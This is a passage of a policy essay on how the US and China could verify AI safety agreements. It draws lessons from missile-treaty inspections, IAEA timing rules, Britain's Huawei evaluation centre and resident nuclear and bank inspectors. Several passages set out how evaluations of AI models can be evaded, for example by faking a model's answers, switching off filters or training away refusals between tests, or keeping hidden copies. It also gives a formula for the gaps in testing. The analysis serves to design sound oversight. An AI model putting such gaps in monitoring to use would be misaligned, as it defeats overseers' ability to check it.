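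The paper focuses particularly on joint research on verification tools and on how both countries could come to trust the results. A state is unlikely to rely on a device or program that its rival designed alone. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and finding arrangements both sides can accept will take further research, testing, and work with governments and companies. They hope to prepare for more capable systems that may need more ambitious measures, so the paper is not a plan that the two governments could sign this winter.

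Their emphasis has support in both countries. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants safety assessments to rest on tests that third parties can repeat. Dong adds that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

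### The case that neither side would admit the other

Sceptics can point first to the distrust between the two governments. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who say that Beijing has long dissembled, including in arms control, and who expect it to use AI talks as cover for objecting to American export controls. ChinaFile allows that they may be right, and notes that the single round of talks in 2024 made no meaningful progress. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why Beijing should show its models to a country that openly tries to hold them back.

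Both governments also treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. According to Tsinghua CISS, an American executive order and a presidential memorandum issued in June 2026 made AI safety part of national security policy. The White House then asked companies to withhold new models even from the British. The same officials seem unlikely to let Chinese evaluators test those models before release, and even less likely to give them standing on-site access.

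Several analysts who favour cooperation have set much lower goals. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) says that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now, and recommends that each country improve safety on its own parallel track. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It considers even a mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft too ambitious for the next phase. A right to examine the other country's unreleased models would go well beyond such a mechanism.

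Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that embedded evaluators solve the problem inside a company, "not between strategic rivals". Having an American evaluator at Anthropic does not show Beijing whether another American laboratory has secretly continued its work. Perfect verification is impossible, but Wagman still wants states to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement becomes the sensible choice.

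The sceptics are probably right about embedded evaluators. A host would bear nearly all the risks described above in return for only the hope that its rival felt less threatened. Reciprocal visits would help, but the country that believed it was ahead would expect to reveal more than it learned. If a host refuses, its rival still has some options. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need the suspected country's approval from those that need little or no access to it, such as watching from outside for unauthorised data centres. These can reveal that a large facility exists, but not how a model inside it behaves.

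The objections are weaker against a small hosted test. If a model is already on sale through an API, a few hundred more questions from a rival reveal little that other users could not learn. Such a test would mainly serve as practice for both sides. Pilots could go further with a method that Charnock and colleagues mention, in which evaluators supply the tests and the developer runs them on its own unreleased checkpoints. Foreign evaluators would not have to enter the building or use the model themselves. The host would see every question and could make up the model's answers, so a cautious visiting state would start with tests it was willing to reveal.

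## What do inspections in other fields show about visits and residence?

From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket factory in Utah, although neither country trusted the other. The two countries later relied on short visits. Nuclear agencies, bank supervisors and the British government have also had to choose between short visits and resident inspectors, and what they inspect changes at very different speeds.

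### Missile plants and missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The plant in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk was especially hard to check. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and rail cars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but nobody could see the difference through a closed canister.

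The treaty therefore let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988 the first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk, and 21 Soviet inspectors reached Magna, Utah, where a plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II. Magna had no look-alike missile, but the United States offered the plant so that both sides would have the same rights.

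The inspectors could not enter either plant. They watched the gates, patrolled the perimeter, and weighed and measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned item. At Votkinsk they had CargoScan, a machine that showed the size of a missile inside its rail car. The second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The Soviet side objected to the machine, and FAS reports that the Americans could use it only after both sides agreed on technical and operational changes. The Americans could also choose a missile eight times a year and look inside its open canister.

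Eight looks were enough to discourage large-scale cheating. If the plant shipped 40 missiles in a year (an invented figure) and one was a disguised SS-20, inspectors choosing eight at random would have had a 20% chance of finding it. With ten SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 92%. The United States could tolerate missing a single missile because it would hardly have changed the military balance. But a host that gets one dangerous AI model past its evaluators can copy it onto thousands of machines.

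New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and relied on visits to verify the limits. Each country could make 18 visits a year. Ten were short-notice inspections of bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The other eight covered sites that held only non-deployed systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both countries used all 18 visits in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications, about five a day.

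| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Residence at one plant in each country | Visits to many bases |
| Limit for each country | 30 inspectors | 18 inspections a year |
| What inspectors checked | Every large vehicle that left | A sample of the declared weapons |
| Main supporting evidence | Imaging and opened canisters | Data exchanges, notifications and satellites |
| How inspections ended | The right expired in 2001 | They stopped during the pandemic and never resumed |

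Residence suited Votkinsk because missiles left throughout the year and any of them could have been illegal. A team that came for one week would have learned only about that week's missiles. The plant also had a gate, so a small team could check everything that came out. New START's limits applied to a large stock of weapons spread over many bases, far too many for permanent teams. The numbers changed slowly, and each country had already told the other what its inspectors should find. A few surprise visits could show whether those declarations were accurate.

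The change from one method to the other took years. In January 1995, a separate treaty, START, added its own monitoring at Votkinsk alongside the INF inspections. When the INF inspections ended in 2001, American monitors stayed there under START alone. START did not allow them to use imaging equipment, but they recorded a unique identifier on each missile. They left when START expired in December 2009, and New START did not provide for their return.

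INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US defence agency DTRA. The treaty continued without inspections. The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The dispute was about a cruise missile, which inspectors at the gate of a ballistic-missile plant would probably never have seen.

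New START's inspections ended with less warning. NTI reports that both sides halted them during the COVID-19 pandemic, that Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and that Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspectors on the ground might have settled whether it did. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. A visiting state should expect to lose its access to AI models in the same way, during a crisis, when it most wants the information.

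Votkinsk is a weaker precedent for embedded evaluators than it first appears. The resident inspectors stayed for years but learned almost nothing about how to build a missile, which is partly why a rival could tolerate them. An evaluator inside an AI company would learn a great deal. A model also has no physical dimension, like a missile's length, that separates dangerous from safe, and the host can use it without moving it past inspectors at a gate. The closest AI equivalent would be hardware that records which weights a declared group of chips loads. Inspectors could guard that hardware without reading training records or talking to researchers.

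### How nuclear inspectors decide when to return

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It decides how often to inspect by first estimating how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The amounts and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The last column gives the agency's traditional goals for detecting a sudden diversion.

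| Material | Amount that matters | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds or mixtures | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

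The estimates are for a country that has already built every facility it needs and practised the steps with substitute materials. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a country where it has found no undeclared material or activities.

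For metal, the goal is a good deal looser than the principle. A country that started the day after a monthly inspection could finish about 20 days before the next one. If the inspectors came on unpredictable days, still once a month on average, the chance that they arrived within a ten-day conversion would be

1 − e^(−10/30) ≈ 0.28, or 28%,

whichever day the country chose to start. To raise the chance to 90%, they would have to come about every four days. At that rate it would be simpler to stay, or to leave cameras and seals behind, as the agency often does.

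The same reasoning applies to AI. The gap between checks should be shorter than the time a dangerous change takes, with enough time left to act on the result. If D is the time the change takes, G the gap between tests, E the length of a test and R the time the visiting state needs to respond, then in the worst case, where the change begins just after a test ends,

G + E + R ≤ D.

Suppose a host needs ten weeks to produce a dangerous new version. With four-week tests and two weeks to respond, the gap between tests can be at most four weeks. Now suppose the host needs only five weeks, the average time between Anthropic's releases of its most capable models in 2026. With four-week tests and one week to respond, each test has to begin as soon as the last one ends.

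The IAEA has estimated D for plutonium, but nobody has measured it for AI models. D also depends on the type of change. The times below are our rough guesses, and they assume, as the IAEA does, that the host has prepared everything in advance.

| Change to a model | Time needed | Checks that could keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off filters, or adding internet access | Minutes to hours | Automatic records that the host cannot alter |
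| Training away its refusals | Hours to days | Automatic records, with evaluators who can respond at once |
| A new round of post-training | Days to weeks | Standing access, or a test after each round |
| A new main training run | Months | Regular visits |

Visits can therefore keep pace with new models, but not with changes to permissions or filters. Even evaluators who are permanently on site would miss a setting that someone changed for one night, unless a reliable log recorded it. A nuclear inspector needs to catch plutonium before it becomes a weapon, whereas a model may have had a dangerous ability for weeks before anybody thought to look for it.

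The IAEA also distinguishes a sudden diversion from a slow one, in which a country removes small amounts that eventually add up to a bomb's worth. Inspectors look for sudden diversion with frequent checks, and for slow diversion by comparing the accounts over a longer period, often a year. AI evaluators could copy this by comparing each new version with the first version they tested as well as with the previous one. Suppose ten updates each raise a model's rate of unauthorised actions by 0.3 percentage points, from 3% to 6% in total. By the formula given earlier for comparing two versions, evaluators would need about 53,000 runs of each version to detect the increase from one update, but only 750 to detect the total increase.

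The agency's list of ways to cheat would be familiar to an AI evaluator: a country can borrow material from another site during an inspection, replace real fuel with dummies, falsify its records, or obstruct inspectors' access. The agency also requires countries to report planned changes to a facility that could affect its inspections, which works much like a re-test trigger.

Inspectors can measure plutonium, and a country that moves 8 kilograms elsewhere has 8 kilograms less at the declared site. A host that copies an AI model still has the original, so a complete inventory does not show that no copy exists. Governments have also not agreed on what counts as the AI equivalent of 8 kilograms.

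Visits to declared sites, however well timed or frequent, also do nothing to uncover secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large covert weapons programme, some of it near nuclear sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, treats this as evidence of the system's limits.

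### Britain's examination of Huawei's software

Unlike nuclear materials, software can get a new version every few weeks. The closest precedent for examining software that keeps changing is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. It opened in November 2010 to help Britain manage the risks of using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, in its telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers.

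In 2014 Britain added an oversight board for the centre, chaired by the head of what is now the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Every year Ernst & Young checked that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The centre had about 40 staff and aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least every two years. The board's annual reports record how its view changed.

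| Year examined | Product evaluations | The board's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | No figure to hand | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | 27 | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | No overall improvement in software quality |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) expressed much more confidence than the board's 2018 report, which Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* covered. Nothing suggests that the board's examiners, whom the NCSC called world-class, had become worse at their job. They had learned more about how Huawei wrote and assembled its software, and found that the problems went beyond individual mistakes. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities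 and other issues, including some serious ones that had remained from earlier versions of the software. A government that had stopped looking in 2016 would have kept a far more favourable opinion.

The examiners also struggled to show that they had read the right code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other software turns it into a binary, the file a machine runs. The centre therefore had to build a binary from the source code it had examined and compare it with the one in British networks. It first tried in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code.

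Years later, one product passed, but no British operator could install that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that it still could not be confident that the software in use was built from exactly the source code that had been reviewed. By the end of that year the centre had matched eight product builds. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) welcomed this but noted that each match was still a special project, when Huawei should have been producing matching code routinely.

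The number of versions slowed the centre's work. In 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei's updates could also change a large part of a product at once. The target for repeat evaluations was two years, and a product could change substantially in that time, so the schedule fell well short of the principle that nuclear inspectors try to follow.

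The centre also needed to check Huawei's repairs. In 2019 it found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and businesses to the network. Huawei fixed them by the agreed date, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections. An AI developer's fix for one failure could also cause another, and evaluators who had already left would not see it.

Britain's freedom to examine what it wanted had limits. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that a contractual matter had in practice restricted the NCSC's choice of products to evaluate. Hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020, though the board judged that this had not harmed the work. But the centre could delay telling Huawei about a flaw serious enough to threaten the whole country, and did so in 2019. British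 officials needed the time to protect their own networks, but an AI company would understandably worry about a foreign government with the same option.

In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. American sanctions had forced the company to redesign products without American parts, and the NCSC doubted it could give enough assurance about the redesigned products. The evaluation centre's findings alone did not cause the decision. The NCSC had said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that no annual report from the oversight board has been published since 2021, so outsiders can no longer follow the evaluation centre's work.

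Britain had two advantages that a state visiting an AI company would lack. Huawei wanted to sell to British operators, so the government could demand repairs and eventually exclude the company. The equipment was also in Britain, where the centre could test it without asking Huawei to run anything.

Checking that the deployed version matches the inspected one should be easier with AI, because a developer does not have to rebuild a model's weights from source code to deploy them. Evaluators can compare the fingerprints of the two files directly. They would still face the same problem as at Huawei with the software around the model, and understanding the weights is much harder than reading source code.

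### Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates America's nuclear power plants, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a pilot programme in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC had residents at every operating site by 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and now has about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. The inspectors read the control room's logs, watch repairs and tests, check that the operator has fixed earlier problems, and listen to employees' safety concerns. They sometimes inspect at night or at weekends.

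In a report to Congress on the early programme, the NRC said that residents went round without an escort and found documents without help. Two residents cannot be experts on everything in a reactor, so specialists from the NRC's regional offices come for particular inspections. This division of work may be the most useful part of the model for AI. A resident who knows the place can judge when something needs a specialist, and the specialist can concentrate on a short, difficult examination.

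It is hard to measure how many accidents residents have prevented. One NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and said some of those finds were significant for safety. An anonymous remark by one of the agency's own staff is thin evidence, but the NRC's recent choices also suggest that it values keeping inspectors on site. In March 2026 it cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, partly in response to an executive order. It still kept at least two residents at every plant, though with narrower reviews, and expected their work to reduce the size and frequency of regional visits (NRC, 2026). According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency also plans to do more inspections remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

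Resident inspectors suit nuclear reactors in ways that they may not suit AI companies. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, under detailed written rules that the NRC can enforce. An AI company can run a model in several countries at once, and a foreign evaluator who finds a problem can only report it.

The largest American banks also have government examiners working on site, but the record there is less encouraging. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office, in what became known as the "London Whale" affair. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had noticed risks in that office years earlier. American Banker's *N.Y. Fed Botched JPMorgan London Whale Scrutiny* reports that the bank's regulator planned examinations for 2008, 2009 and 2010 but carried out none because other work took priority.

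Washington Examiner's *Federal Reserve failed to act on 'London Whale' losses at JPMorgan* reports that the New York Fed also failed to alert the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator. The Federal Reserve's inspector general called this a missed opportunity. But Pacific Standard's *Turmoil at JPMorgan* points out that the inspector general did not go as far as saying the New York Fed could have detected the trading risk in time.

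The examiners were already in the building and had seen something worrying, but they lacked the time to follow it up, or a rule that made them do so. An agreement on AI could address this by listing findings that require evaluators to run a full test within a set number of days, whatever else they have planned. If two teams share the work, for example one from each country, the agreement could also require each to tell the other about serious concerns.

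### When inspectors grow too close to the inspected

In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned a confidential review, led by Columbia University finance professor David Beim, of how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) says the review found that examiners with offices inside the banks lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, and that the Fed's culture did not encourage them to. Many were reluctant to press the banks for changes.

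*Inside New York Fed* (Common Dreams, 2014) describes a report by Beim that quotes some staff as saying supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor spoke of "regulatory capture", in which an agency begins to serve the companies it should be watching. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their work and often thought a "non-confrontational style" would help.

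An embedded AI evaluator would feel the same pressure. The most useful information comes from engineers who choose to help, and they may share less after the evaluator writes a harsh report.

The review is still weaker evidence against residence than it may seem. It relied on interviews after a disaster and had no comparable group of supervisors who worked elsewhere. It also blamed managers at the Fed, and examiners would have had the same managers if they had worked outside the banks. Layers of internal checking weakened findings, and examiners were demoralised when their superiors did not support them against a bank's complaints.

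The missile inspectors also became close to their hosts, with no obvious harm. The Moscow Times (2012) reports lasting friendships between Americans and Russians who worked under the INF Treaty, and marriages that came out of that work. But inspectors at Votkinsk mostly measured things, and friendship with the plant's staff could not change the length of a missile stage. Sympathy can much more easily sway a bank examiner deciding whether a risk is excessive, or an AI evaluator deciding whether a model's odd behaviour is serious.

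Measured tasks with limits agreed in advance would therefore protect evaluators' independence, but only on questions that a measurement can answer. For other questions, regulators limit inspectors' social contact and rotate them. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees, requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and limits them to seven years at any one plant. The American monitors at Votkinsk served 3, 6 or 18 weeks at a time in the 2000s.

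Rotation leaves resident inspectors with less experience. Congress raised the danger of lost objectivity in the early years of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident programme, but by the late 1990s the agency was also worried about inspectors' lack of experience. In a paper on balancing objectivity and expertise, it reported that residents had less experience on average than in the past, and that more had left the programme in each of the previous four years (NRC, 1997).

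If a new evaluator needs six months to learn a company's systems, that takes up half of a one-year posting, 17% of a three-year posting and 7% of a seven-year posting. With two evaluators on four-year postings that start two years apart, at least one would always have two years' experience. Postings may suit AI companies better if they are shorter than those at reactors, because much of what an evaluator learns about AI systems goes out of date.

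Rotation deals with evaluators who have become too friendly with the host. A rival state's evaluators may have the opposite bias, because their government expects them to find something wrong and may doubt their loyalty if they don't. Replacements from the same government would bring the same bias. The host would have more reason to accept a bad finding if its own experts could repeat the test. If the evaluators had written down beforehand what would count as a failure, the visiting state would have more reason to believe a good finding.
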